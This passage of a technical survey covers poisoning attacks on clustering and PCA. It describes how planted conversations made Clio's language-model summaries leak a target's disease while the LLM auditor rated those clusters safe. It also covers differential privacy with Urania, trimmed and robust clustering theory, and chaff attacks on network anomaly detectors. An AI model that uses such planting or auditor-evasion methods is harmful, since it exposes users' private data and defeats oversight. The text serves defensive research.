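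| Gemma | 39 | 44 | 19 |
| LLaMA | 51 | 42 | 20 |
| Claude | 49 | 39 | 17 |

The last column has lower numbers but is the most worrying, because it shows that the attacker can tell when she has learnt something. In that column she answers only if a description reveals the disease, and all of her answers were right except one in the Qwen runs. The study's headline figure, up to 65 per cent, matches the Qwen row, but Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. The Claude row is the closest to the original system, but it isn't an exact match because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the two models that Clio first used.

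An attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one did better. On a new set of target chats, she could identify the disease without guessing in 77 per cent of cases with Qwen and 26 per cent with Claude. If she also guessed, her success rate with Qwen was close to 100 per cent, but some of that gain did not come from Clio, because knowing more symptoms makes a disease easier to guess.

The attacker could answer for a smaller share of chats as the dataset grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share fell from 26 per cent among 1,000 conversations to 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so a larger dataset had more and narrower clusters, and the planted chats fell into the target's cluster less often. The researchers still regard 2 per cent as a serious breach because every answer was correct,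 whereas guesses from the symptoms were right 53.2 per cent of the time.

The method also worked outside medicine. It recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 chats that asked Claude to build an app. But the chats asked for the key to appear unchanged, which must have helped keep it in the first summary.

Annamalai and colleagues left the final audit out of these runs and tested it separately. They gave the auditing model 163 clusters from which the attack had extracted a disease. It rated none of them 1 or 2, and more than half received a 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that the symptoms were common. This would be fair if 50 real people fitted the description, but 49 of them are fake, and the text alone does not show this.

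A human reviewer might be more suspicious of a description that lists one patient's age and symptoms, so the researchers built a version that hides the disease in a description of a harmless-sounding task. This lowered the share of answers from 26 to 25 per cent with Claude and from 37 to 13 per cent with Gemma. The researchers checked how often personal details remained in the descriptions, but they did not test the descriptions on human reviewers or attack Anthropic's live system or any real user's conversation.

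### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes three studies that it let outside researchers conduct through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic published the resulting cluster descriptions. Publication affects the risk because an attacker gains nothing from descriptions she cannot read. Soon after the Cliopatra study appeared, Ted had conceded that Clio might not need stronger protection in practice, partly because he believed that Anthropic did not share the data publicly.

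Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls an attack with planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know the researchers' question or the dates of the sample until the study was over. Her conversations would also have to be drawn in the random sample, end up in one cluster and pass both automated and human review.

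Sampling is the best of these arguments. If a study draws one conversation in a hundred, the attacker has to plant about 4,900 to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation still has only a one in a hundred chance of being drawn. Planting far more than she needs does not solve the problem. Annamalai and colleagues found that 1,000 planted chats were clustered with the target's about as often as 49 were, but a description based on 50 of those 1,001 chats would include the target's only 5 per cent of the time. An attack on one chosen person is therefore unlikely to succeed. An attacker who targets many people and doesn't mind which of them she exposes has a better chance, although Annamalai and colleagues have not tested how several sets of planted chats would affect the clustering.

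Anthropic also asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. In two weeks the group identified nobody, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This exercise didn't test injection, because the group received finished clusters of conversations from April and May and could not plant any of its own. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. An attacker would then need more accounts, but she could still control every account in the cluster except her target's.

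### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the minimum group size with a limit on how much any one record can affect the output. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

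Here ε is, by convention, a privacy parameter and not the contamination fraction. Smaller values protect better. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. If ε is 0.1, adding somebody's conversation can raise the probability of any output to at most about 1.11 times what it was, plus δ, so a reader of the output can hardly tell whether the conversation was included.

The inequality must hold for every dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote every record except the target's. The attacker's conversations are in both D and D′, so they do not weaken the target's protection.

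The limit is looser for groups of records. If the datasets differ by m records, applying the inequality m times gives a factor of e^(mε), ignoring δ. When ε is 0.1, this factor is 2.7 for 10 records and 134 for 49. Differential privacy can therefore stop an attacker who plants 49 records from learning much about one other person, but it gives only weak assurance that those records have not distorted the clustering.

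### What Urania gains and loses

Liu and colleagues apply this to conversations in a system called Urania. Much as Clio does, it starts with a summary and a vector for each conversation. Its version of k-means then adds noise and releases only the cluster centres. Urania also adds noise to the size of each cluster before deciding whether to keep the cluster. A language model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords. A planted instruction never reaches that model and can at most change the keywords of the attacker's own conversation.

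The noise has a standard deviation of about 7 per keyword at the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tried, and about 1.4 at the loosest. The strictest setting hides a disease mentioned in only one conversation, but the loosest may leave it detectable.

The Urania researchers compared their system with a simplified version of Clio that they built, because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. Without any noise, Urania covered 91 per cent of the topics that the simplified Clio found. This fell to 72 per cent at the loosest private setting and 8 per cent at the strictest, while the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers largely blame the private k-means step, which placed many centres where there were no conversations.

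When language models compared the two systems' summaries, they chose Urania's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored each summary separately gave both systems an average below 1.4 out of 5. Urania's summaries also tend to be vague. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

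Liu and colleagues tried to detect from the summaries whether a dataset of 100 conversations included a sensitive one. Their test scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not inject any conversations, and the success of Cliopatra suggests that a determined attacker can extract much more than this simple test indicates.

Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on Urania, using the list of diseases as the keywords to give the attacker the best chance. Peter Kairouz co-wrote both studies. With a privacy parameter of 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it. With a parameter of 50, 58 to 100 per cent of the answers were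 right.

The formula guarantees almost nothing at these values. An ε of 25 allows one conversation to make an output 72 billion times more likely, so the protection the researchers measured came from how the noise happened to work against this particular attack. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the parameters for all the steps add up to 5 at the strictest setting, which allows a factor of about 150, and to 17 at the loosest, which allows a factor of about 24 million. Urania found only 8 per cent of the topics at the strictest setting.

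*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) has since applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana to create or edit images. But Urania's guarantee covers only a single conversation. A user who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations is protected only by the group limit, which allows a factor of about 485 million even at a parameter of 1.

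## Which clustering methods hold when some of the data is hostile?

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues knew of no countermeasure designed for attacks on clustering. By then, statisticians had spent sixteen years working on a method for the related problem of clustering data with gross errors. Its guarantees also hold against an attacker who injects records, as long as the genuine clusters are well separated and the attacker controls fewer records than the smallest cluster contains.

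### Leaving records out

Replacing the squared distances in k-means with plain ones helps only a little, even though the median resists far outliers and the mean does not. In the earlier example with 50 honest records at 0 and 50 at 10, a single forged record must lie beyond 510 to merge the two groups, instead of beyond 60.5. If the attacker places the forged records at 30, it takes 26 of them instead of 8. García-Escudero and Gordaliza showed in 1999, in *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, that the weakness remains for any penalty of this kind, even one that limits how hard each record can pull on a centre. The number of centres is fixed, and a record that lies far enough away always gets one of its own, which leaves one fewer for the honest data.

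Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán (1997), in *Trimmed k-means*, let the method leave some records out altogether. The analyst chooses a trimming level τ, and the method looks for the K centres and the set T of discarded records that give the lowest total:

$$\min_{T,\;c_1,\dots,c_K}\;\sum_{x\notin T}\;\min_{k}\|x-c_k\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad |T|=\tau n$$

The method is called "impartial trimming" because the data determine which records it discards. An analyst could trim a single list of numbers by dropping the largest and smallest, but records with many features have no such order. *Robustness and Outliers*, by García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, gives two examples with three clusters and 10 per cent trimming. The method discards scattered outliers in one example and bridge points between the clusters in the other.

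The algorithm differs from ordinary k-means in that each round uses only the share 1 − τ of records closest to their nearest centres. It starts from K random centres, selects these records, assigns each to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its records. It repeats this until the centres stop moving. Each round selects from the full dataset, so a record discarded in one round can return in the next.

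Suppose the analyst trims 12 records in the example, and the attacker adds her 8 records at 30. The best solution discards all 8, along with four honest records because the method always trims 12, and puts the centres at 0 and 10, for a total of zero. A bad start can still give the wrong grouping. If the algorithm starts with centres at 10 and 30, it stops with the forged records in their own cluster and the honest groups merged, at a total of about 2,159. Repeated runs help the defender here, whereas with ordinary k-means ten runs raised the attacker's chances. At least 43 per cent of random starts lead to the correct grouping, which has the lowest total, so an analyst who keeps the best of ten runs finds it more than 99 per cent of the time.

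An adaptive attacker who knows that the analyst trims 12 records can add more. If she places them at 30, she needs 19 to make the method merge the honest groups. Trimming 12 of these would leave seven, which would add 2,456 to the sum of squared distances if they joined the upper group. Merging the honest groups and discarding 12 honest records gives a smaller sum. If she can place records at 57 or beyond, 13 are enough. With 12 or fewer, she cannot merge the groups, however far away she places her records.

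Trimmed k-means, like k-means, tends to find round clusters of similar size. TCLUST, a later method, also fits the shape and size of each cluster, with a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest spread. Without this limit, the measure of fit could grow without bound if one cluster shrank onto a single record. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni (2024), in *A General Theory for Robust Clustering via Trimmed Mean*, trim within each cluster when they recompute its centre, and combine this with a robust choice of starting centres. They aim for guarantees both for data under attack and for data with heavy tails, where even honest records often lie far from their centre.

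### Why the guarantee depends on the data

Unlike the mean, a clustering method can have different breakdown points on datasets of the same size, because some datasets are unstable before any attack. Suppose an analyst asks for three clusters, but the honest records form four groups: 50 at 0, 51 at 10, 51 at 20 and 49 at 30. K-means merges the last two groups, because the total squared distance from records to their cluster centres is then 2,499, compared with 2,525 if it merged the first two. If an attacker adds two records at 30, merging the last two gives 2,550, so k-means merges the first two instead. The added records are exact copies of honest ones, so no filter could pick them out. Trimming two records does not prevent the switch either.

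García-Escudero and Gordaliza therefore proposed comparing methods only on data with clear clusters, and later researchers formalized this as a condition on how far apart the clusters must be. García-Escudero and colleagues report that, under this condition, the breakdown point of several trimmed methods, including TCLUST, approaches the trimming level as the dataset grows. The breakdown point of the same methods without trimming stays at zero.

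Even in one dataset, some clusters may be safer than others. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, therefore measures robustness separately for each cluster. Let C be an honest cluster, and let D be the honest members of a cluster found after the attack. Their similarity is

$$\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C\cup D|}$$

and C has dissolved if no cluster in the new result gives a value above one half. If a cluster of 60 merges with one of 40, the larger cluster survives with a similarity of 0.6 and the smaller one dissolves. The dissolution point is the smallest share of added records that can do this. For well-separated clusters, Hennig proved that trimmed k-means resists dissolution and that ordinary k-means with a fixed K does not.

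The proofs that forged records can ruin k-means let the attacker place them as far away as she likes. *Clustering Oligarchies* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2013) confines all the data, forged or honest, to a space of limited width, and k-means then does much better than the linkage methods. Suppose the six honest records are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, one forged record is at 23, and the analyst asks for two clusters. K-means keeps the two honest groups apart, because the total squared distance to the cluster means is then 112, against 154 if they are merged. Single, complete and average linkage (which uses the mean distance between two groups) all merge the honest six and give the forged record its own cluster. The paper proves that k − 1 forged records can ruin a linkage clustering into k clusters, however large and well separated the honest clusters are.

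The starting centres also matter. K-means often starts from centres that lie far apart, in this example 0 and 23. The algorithm then stops with 10 and 11 in the same cluster as 0, 1 and 2. Ackerman and colleagues prove that starting this way makes k-means as vulnerable as linkage, whereas random starts give it roughly the same protection as its formula.

How much protection that is can be read from their theorem. Let δ be the share of honest pairs that are together in one result and apart in the other. With n honest records in k clusters of equal size, and m forged records, they prove that

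$$\delta\le\frac{8}{a^2}\Big(1+\frac{4m}{n s^2}\Big)+\frac{2}{k}$$

Here s is the width of the widest cluster as a fraction of the whole space, and every distance between clusters is more than a times every distance within one. The theorem establishes a real difference between the methods, but its bound is generally too loose for an analyst to rely on. For two clusters the last term is 1, which allows any result. For ten it is 0.2, which would allow even merging the ten clusters into five pairs, since that changes only about 10 per cent of the honest pairs. And because a times s cannot exceed 1, the term with m is larger than 32m/n, so the bound is useless once there is one forged record for every 32 honest ones.

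Linkage methods are weak here only because the analyst asked for a fixed number of clusters. If she cuts the tree at a height of 5 instead, single linkage leaves the record at 23 on its own and keeps both honest groups. Hennig proved that single and complete linkage with a fixed height resist dissolution by distant records when the clusters are well separated. Forged records can still bridge two clusters, but g of them can close a gap of at most (g + 1) times the height. At a height of 5, an attacker needs 19 records to cross a gap of 100, so the method protects clusters that far apart only if the attacker can't register 19 accounts.

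A 2010 method by Balcan and Gupta, which García-Escudero and colleagues describe, addresses bridges more directly. It first gathers records that share many neighbours into small groups. It then merges two groups only if, for at least half the records in one, the median distance to the records of the other is small. Suppose one group has records at 0, 1 and 2, the other has records at 10, 11 and 12, and a bridge point at 6 has joined the first. Single linkage with a cut at 5 would merge the groups, because the bridge point is only 4 away from the record at 10. But the median distance from the record at 10 to the enlarged group is 8.5, and the medians for the records at 11 and 12 are larger. To lower these medians much, the attacker would need about as many records as the group has honest members. The method's guarantee requires that, for most records, nearly all the nearest neighbours belong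 to the same cluster as the record itself.

Ackerman and colleagues found that no method with a fixed number of clusters can both resist small groups of forged records and always find well-separated clusters. In *Clustering in the presence of background noise*, Ben-David and Haghtalab therefore allow the algorithm to return one extra set as a "garbage collector". The discarded set in trimmed k-means serves the same purpose.

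### Mixtures and the price of high dimension

Analysts who cluster by fitting a mixture of normal distributions often add a noise component, which spreads a low, constant density over the region that contains the data, so that a record too far from every cluster counts as noise. But an attacker can enlarge that region. If the honest data span 100 units and she places one record a million units away, the noise density falls by a factor of about 10,000, and the fit may again give a far record its own cluster. García-Escudero and colleagues report that a single record can therefore still break the method, although it has to be very extreme. Hennig instead fixes the noise density at a constant that does not depend on the data, which gives a breakdown point above zero if the clusters are clear enough.

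These methods have far more to estimate when the data has many features. A cluster in 100 dimensions has 5,050 separate variances and covariances. One way to reduce this number is to assume that each cluster lies near its own low-dimensional subspace. García-Escudero's 2025 conference talk, *Robust clustering in higher dimensions*, presents trimmed methods that make this assumption.

Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. If each feature within a cluster has a standard deviation of 1, two records from the same cluster in 10,000 dimensions have a squared distance of about 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 283. Two records from different clusters whose centres are 5 units apart have a squared distance of about 20,025. The difference of 25 is much smaller than the random variation, so single linkage cannot find the clusters even without an attacker. Projecting the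 data onto the principal subspace before clustering reduces the problem to about k dimensions for k clusters. Until 2017, the best efficient algorithms still needed the centres to be roughly k^(1/4) standard deviations apart.

Three groups of researchers broke this barrier at about the same time, with papers at the same 2018 conference. Two of them used higher moments, which are averages of powers above the second. Take a candidate group S of records. Suppose that in every direction the average t-th power of the distance from the mean of S is at most M, for some even t. If a share α of S comes from one true cluster, those records have a mean no farther from the mean of S than

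$$\left(\frac{M}{\alpha}\right)^{1/t}$$

With 100 clusters of equal size and no forgeries, at least a hundredth of any group's records come from a single true cluster. For normal distributions the bound is 10 standard deviations with t = 2, 4.2 with t = 4 and 3.2 with t = 8. If the true centres are more than a few times this distance apart, a group that passes the test cannot have a substantial share of its records from each of two clusters. The group may also contain forged records, but they have to pass the same test, which limits how far they can shift its mean.

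There are infinitely many directions to check, and no fast exact method is known for checking them all when t is 4 or more. The algorithms instead search for groups whose moment bound has a sum-of-squares certificate, which is a proof that the bound minus the moment equals a sum of squares, whatever the direction. For example, 2xy ≤ x² + y² holds for all x and y because the difference between the two sides is (x − y)², and a square is never negative. A computer can search for such proofs efficiently. Some groups satisfy the bound without having a certificate, but samples from normal and many other distributions do have one, so the honest clusters qualify.

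Hopkins and Li showed in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* (2017) that a separation of k^γ is enough for round normal clusters, for any γ above zero, with a running time of about (dk)^(1/γ²), up to a constant in the exponent. Their result for forged records concerns the mean of a single distribution. Kothari and Steinhardt treat clustering with forged records in *Better Agnostic Clustering Via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (2017), which became part of a 2018 paper with David Steurer. Their algorithm recovers the approximate centres even when an attacker injects arbitrary records, if those records make up a smaller share of the data than the smallest cluster. It needs a separation on the order of k^γ and runs in time about d^(1/γ), up to a constant in the exponent. The clusters need not be normal, or even have the same shape. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart reached a similar separation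 in 2018 without sum-of-squares certificates, by producing a list of possible centres.

These results prove what is possible, but the algorithms are impractical for a malware collection. With 100 features and t = 8, the certificate for a single candidate group is a table with 4.4 million rows and as many columns. The gain in separation is also smaller than it looks. For 100 clusters, k^(1/4) is 3.2 and k^0.1 is 1.6, so the constants that the theorems leave out may matter more than the exponent.

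A perturbation attacker, who changes every record slightly, requires a different defence because no honest records remain. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can change each feature by a small amount. In 10,000 dimensions, changes of 0.05 per feature can move a record by 5 units in total, but by at most 0.1 along a direction that gives equal weight to four features and none to the rest. The paper therefore projects the data onto a subspace made of directions that weight only a few features before running k-means. This works if the clusters differ mainly on a few features, but it does not protect against injected records that lie far from the rest.

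### The forged cluster

No algorithm, however slow, can remove the condition on the smallest cluster. Suppose the honest data are 50 records at 0, 50 at 10 and 10 at 20, and the attacker adds 10 records at 30. An analyst who knows that there are three real clusters finds two groups of ten and has to reject one. But the data would be identical if the group at 30 were honest and the attacker had added the one at 20. An algorithm would return the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

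Under the strong contamination model, five records are enough, because the attacker can move half of the honest group from 20 to 30, leaving two groups of five. García-Escudero and colleagues put the limit at the smallest cluster's share of the data if the attacker adds records, and at half that share if she replaces them. When a malware family has only three known samples, three forged files can create a rival family that looks just as real.

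Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, makes a related point about data with no attacker. He knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster, and even a cluster with one member is not necessarily wrong. A high breakdown point can therefore be a fault, because a method that ignores every group smaller than 20 per cent of the data also ignores every real cluster that small.

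### A list of answers and a few trusted records

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) proposed a way to work beyond this limit. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm may return several answers and has to guarantee only that one of them is close to the truth, so forgeries can outnumber honest records many times over. Suppose a fifth of the records come from the distribution of interest, and an attacker arranges the rest into four convincing copies of it, each centred elsewhere. An algorithm that returned one mean would have to guess which group was real, but a list of five means can include the right one. In general, if a share α of the data is honest, the list needs about 1/α entries.

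Charikar and colleagues showed how to find such a list efficiently. If the honest distribution has a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, one entry lies within about 1/√α of the true mean, ignoring constants and logarithms. That distance is about 2.2 when a fifth of the data is honest and 10 when a hundredth is. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart reduced the error for normal distributions to α^(−1/(2p)), with a running time that grows with p. At p = 4 and α = 0.01, the error is 1.8 before constants.

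A list of candidates for one mean can also be used to cluster the data. For any one cluster, the records in all the others come from the wrong distribution, just as injected records do. If each of k clusters holds about 1/k of the data, a list that works for every share of this size must contain an entry near the centre of each cluster. The algorithm can then merge entries that lie close together and assign every record to the nearest remaining entry. If the attacker has enough records to forge a cluster, the list will contain that cluster's centre too. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev et al., 2024) studies this case and finds that the list has to be longer than the number of true clusters, but not by much.

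Selecting the right entry requires information from outside the data. Charikar and colleagues use a small set of records that the analyst has verified, such as malware samples that an expert has taken apart by hand. Very few may be enough. Suppose a list has five entries, one of them accurate, all at least 4 standard deviations apart. The average of four trusted records varies by only half a standard deviation along the line between any two entries, so it is closer to a wrong entry than to the accurate one less than once in 7,000 tries. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features. But the trusted records must come from the group that the analyst wants to find, and the attacker must not have supplied them.

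*Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) uses labels inside the clustering itself. The method is for security data in which an analyst has marked a few records as normal or as attacks. A simple classifier learns from these labels and gives every other record a score between 0 for an attack and 1 for normal. The method stretches the scores to a scale from −30 to 30 and multiplies each by the number of records nearby. It builds clusters from records with a high result, much as DBSCAN builds them from core points. A record halfway between normal and attack has a stretched score near zero, so even a dense bridge of such records between the two groups is not used to build clusters.

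The method then clusters all the records again without the labels and compares the results. This shows which large clusters contain both normal and attack regions, and where those regions overlap. It then draws "defensive walls" well inside the normal regions, and everything outside them needs inspection. Wei and colleagues compare this to airport security, where a few passengers use a fast lane and everyone else goes through the full check. They accept that many honest records end up outside the walls. The labels would probably not stop an attacker who joins two normal clusters, as in the attack on the app plagiarism tool AnDarwin, because the records she adds to connect them would all score as normal.

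### What trimming throws away

A trimmed method discards whatever share of the data the analyst has chosen, even if nobody has attacked the data. García-Escudero and colleagues apply TCLUST to six measurements of each of 200 old Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit. They ask for two clusters and trim 8 per cent, or 16 notes. One cluster contains most of the genuine notes and the other most of the counterfeits. The discarded notes include 15 counterfeits with a pattern of their own, which earlier researchers had already noticed. Discarding them does little harm if the analyst only wants to separate real money from fake, but a detective who wants to know how many forgers are at work would find the evidence for a second one among the discarded notes.

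The trimming level should therefore stay below the size of the smallest group that matters, but the analyst cannot learn that size from the data. Hennig argues that somebody has to decide it from knowledge of the subject, and that methods without such a setting only hide the decision. García-Escudero and colleagues recommend running the method at several trimming levels and with several numbers of clusters, to see at which level a group disappears. They do not think an automatic procedure could or should choose the number of clusters, the trimming level and the permitted differences in shape all at once.

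An attacker can also use the trimming to remove a small group of honest records. Suppose the honest records are again 50 at 0, 50 at 10 and 10 at 20, and the analyst asks for three clusters and trims 12 records. If the attacker adds 13 records at 30, the best solution keeps her records as the third cluster and discards all ten honest records at 20 and two others. Ordinary k-means would have put the ten in a cluster with her 13, where the analyst could still have found them.

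## How does an attacker turn the directions that PCA finds?

An attacker can replace one of the directions that PCA keeps by adding enough variance along another. In the best-known demonstration, which used traffic from an American research network, adding a modest amount of traffic caused a PCA-based detector to miss later attacks.

### Adding variance along a second axis

Suppose n honest records have a mean of zero, a variance of 4 along the first axis and a variance of 1 along every other. An attacker adds m records on the second axis, half at a distance t on one side and half at the same distance on the other, so that the mean doesn't move. The honest records have a sum of squares of 4n along the first axis and n along the second. The forged records add mt² to the second sum and nothing to the first, so the second axis becomes PCA's top direction once

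$$n+mt^2>4n\qquad\text{or}\qquad mt^2>3n$$

With 100,000 honest records and 1,000 forged ones, t has to exceed 17.3. In two dimensions, a record that far out would be obvious. In 400 dimensions, an honest record has a length of about 20 because the small deviations along all the axes add up. The attacker can therefore place her records at 20 without being caught by a check on length, and at that distance 751 forged records are enough.

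Checking each feature separately may not help either, because the attacker's direction can combine many features. If it gives equal weight to 399 features, a record 20 units from the centre in that direction has a value of about 1 or −1 on each of them, which is one standard deviation. The forged records stand out only along the attacker's direction, where they lie 20 standard deviations from the centre. An analyst who plots the data along the new top direction would see them, and some robust methods with guarantees build on this.

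The attacker needs fewer records when the data has more dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, where an honest record has a length of about 100, the attacker needs 31 records of that length among 100,000.

The 3 in the formula is the difference between the two variances. If PCA keeps k directions, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances in descending order, the attacker has to overcome the gap between the last direction kept and the first one dropped:

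$$mt^2>n(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})$$

If the variances in the example were 4 and 3.9, 26 forged records at a distance of 20 would be enough. The analyst can influence the gap by choosing how many directions to keep. With variances of 10, 9.9 and 1, the gap protecting her is 0.1 if she keeps one direction and 8.9 if she keeps two. If she keeps two, the attacker could still swap the first two directions, but the principal subspace would be the same.

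An attacker who cannot afford the full amount can still tilt the top direction by placing her records at an angle between the two axes. The largest tilt she can achieve is

$$\theta=\tfrac12\arcsin\frac{mt^2}{n(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)}$$

With half the required amount, the attacker can tilt the direction by 15 degrees. The tilt approaches 45 degrees as she nears the threshold, and beyond it she can turn the direction by 90 degrees.

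### Hiding a flood of traffic

In 2004 Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed using PCA to detect unusual traffic in backbone networks, which carry data between cities. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, may have to cross such a network. On any one link, the flood can be hard to distinguish from other traffic. But ordinary traffic rises and falls together on many links, so measurements of all the links lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and a flood from one city to another usually moves the measurements away from that subspace.

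In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues showed how an attacker could defeat this detector. They published a fuller study, with a defence, a year later. They used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 access points. Every five minutes, the network recorded the volume of traffic on 54 links. That number counts each direction separately and includes the links that carry traffic in and out at each access point. A week of data consists of 2,016 records with 54 values each.

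The detector keeps four principal directions as the normal subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace and μ the mean, it raises an alarm about a measurement y when

$$\|(I-P)(y-\mu)\|^2>Q$$

The left side is the squared distance from the normal subspace, and the threshold Q depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

Let a be a vector with a 1 for every link on the route from one access point to another and a 0 for every other link. A flood of volume δ along this route adds δa to the measurement. If φ is the angle between a and the normal subspace, the flood pushes the measurement a distance δ‖a‖ sin φ away from the subspace. An attacker who turns the subspace until φ falls from 60 to 20 degrees can send a flood 2.5 times as large without pushing the measurement any farther from it.

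To turn the subspace, the attacker sends useless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route during the week in which the detector learns what is normal. She needs control of some customers' machines where the route begins, or of a router there. She cannot delay or delete other people's traffic. Although she adds traffic, this is a perturbation attack in terms of records, because the chaff changes the values of the 2,016 records without adding new ones. It can only increase those values, and in the realistic versions of the attack it affects only the links on one route.

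### When to send the chaff

The study, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first knows nothing about the traffic and decides at random, in each five-minute interval, whether to add a fixed amount. The second can see the current volume on the link where her traffic enters the network, and adds chaff only when that volume y is above some level α, usually the mean:

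$$c=\big(\max\{0,\,y-\alpha\}\big)^{\theta}$$

Here θ sets the strength of the attack. The researchers named this scheme Add-More-If-Bigger.

The timing of the attacker's added traffic matters because PCA depends on variance, not volume. Suppose the traffic on a link alternates between 8 and 12 units, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 4. Adding a constant 1 unit raises the mean to 11 and leaves the variance at 4. Adding 2 units half the time at random also raises the mean to 11, but it raises the variance to 5. Adding 2 units only at the peaks makes the traffic alternate between 8 and 14, which gives the same mean of 11 but a variance of 9.

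The third attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method. Finding her best plan exactly is too hard, so they solved a simplified version of the problem. In that solution, her extra knowledge improved only the timing of the chaff. She still added it only to the links on the route she planned to attack later, as the less informed attackers do, even though the busiest routes have the most influence on the principal directions.

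### One week and several weeks

To measure the damage, the researchers trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic with chaff added and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in each of the 2,016 intervals, about 290,000 floods in all, and counted how many the detector missed. All the floods had the same size, a drawback the researchers acknowledge. They chose the two weeks in which the clean detector missed the fewest floods.

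| Attack | Extra traffic on the links used | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% |
| One week, sees one link | 10% | 28% |
| One week, sees everything | 10% | 38% |
| One week, sees everything | about 30% | about 90% |
| Three weeks, 5% growth a week | 16% by the third week | 50% |
| Three weeks, 15% growth a week | 52% by the third week | more than 70% |

The figures for the attacker who sees one link vary a little between publications. The 2008 abstract gives a rise from 4 to 24 per cent for the same 10 per cent of extra traffic, and Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes a sevenfold increase. A 28 per cent chance is still useful to the attacker, who can try again in a later interval, although each failed attempt sets off an alarm.

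The operator cannot repair the detector by moving the threshold. A lower threshold catches more floods but also causes more false alarms. With 20 per cent chaff, the detector was already close to random guessing on average at every threshold. Keeping more principal directions did not help either.

The last two rows of the table come from a slower attack. Because traffic patterns change, operators retrain the detector regularly, for example every week on the previous week's data, leaving out any intervals in which it raised an alarm. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Each new detector is trained on data that the previous one accepted, so its model of normal traffic shifts to include more chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice its water warming up.

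In the tests, the amount of chaff grew by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent a week. At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff throughout. At 15 per cent, it rejected a relatively large share at first, but after a month the rejection rate fell to the same level.

The slow attack's main advantage is that traffic never jumps by more than 5 per cent from one week to the next. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same work, presents the attack as a way to send much less chaff, but the figures don't support that. A one-week attack needed about 18 per cent extra traffic to hide half the floods. Growth of 5 per cent a week compounds to about 16 per cent in the third week, which is not much less, and the chaff over all three weeks exceeds the one-week total.

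This comparison is also rough because the slow attacks ran on simulated traffic. The researchers had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. So they instead simulated weeks with a steady pattern, fitted to one real week, and argued that a detector that fails in this easy case has a serious problem. With real traffic, an operator would also have to distinguish a slow attack from an ordinary change in how people use the network.

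### A robust replacement and its costs

Their defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures spread. It uses PCA-GRID, a method by the statistician Christophe Croux and colleagues, which looks for the direction with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the largest standard deviation. For numbers r₁ to rₙ, this is

$$\mathrm{MAD}=1.486\times\operatorname{median}_i\big|\,r_i-\operatorname{median}_j r_j\,\big|$$

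The factor makes the result match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. PCA-GRID also centres the data on the spatial median instead of the mean. The spatial median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the records.

In the example with 100,000 honest records, 1,000 forged ones at a distance of 20 turn PCA's top direction by 90 degrees. The MAD stays at about 1.98 along the first axis and 1.01 along the second. The direction with the largest MAD tilts by about 4 degrees, just enough for the forged records to fall outside the median distance and raise it slightly.

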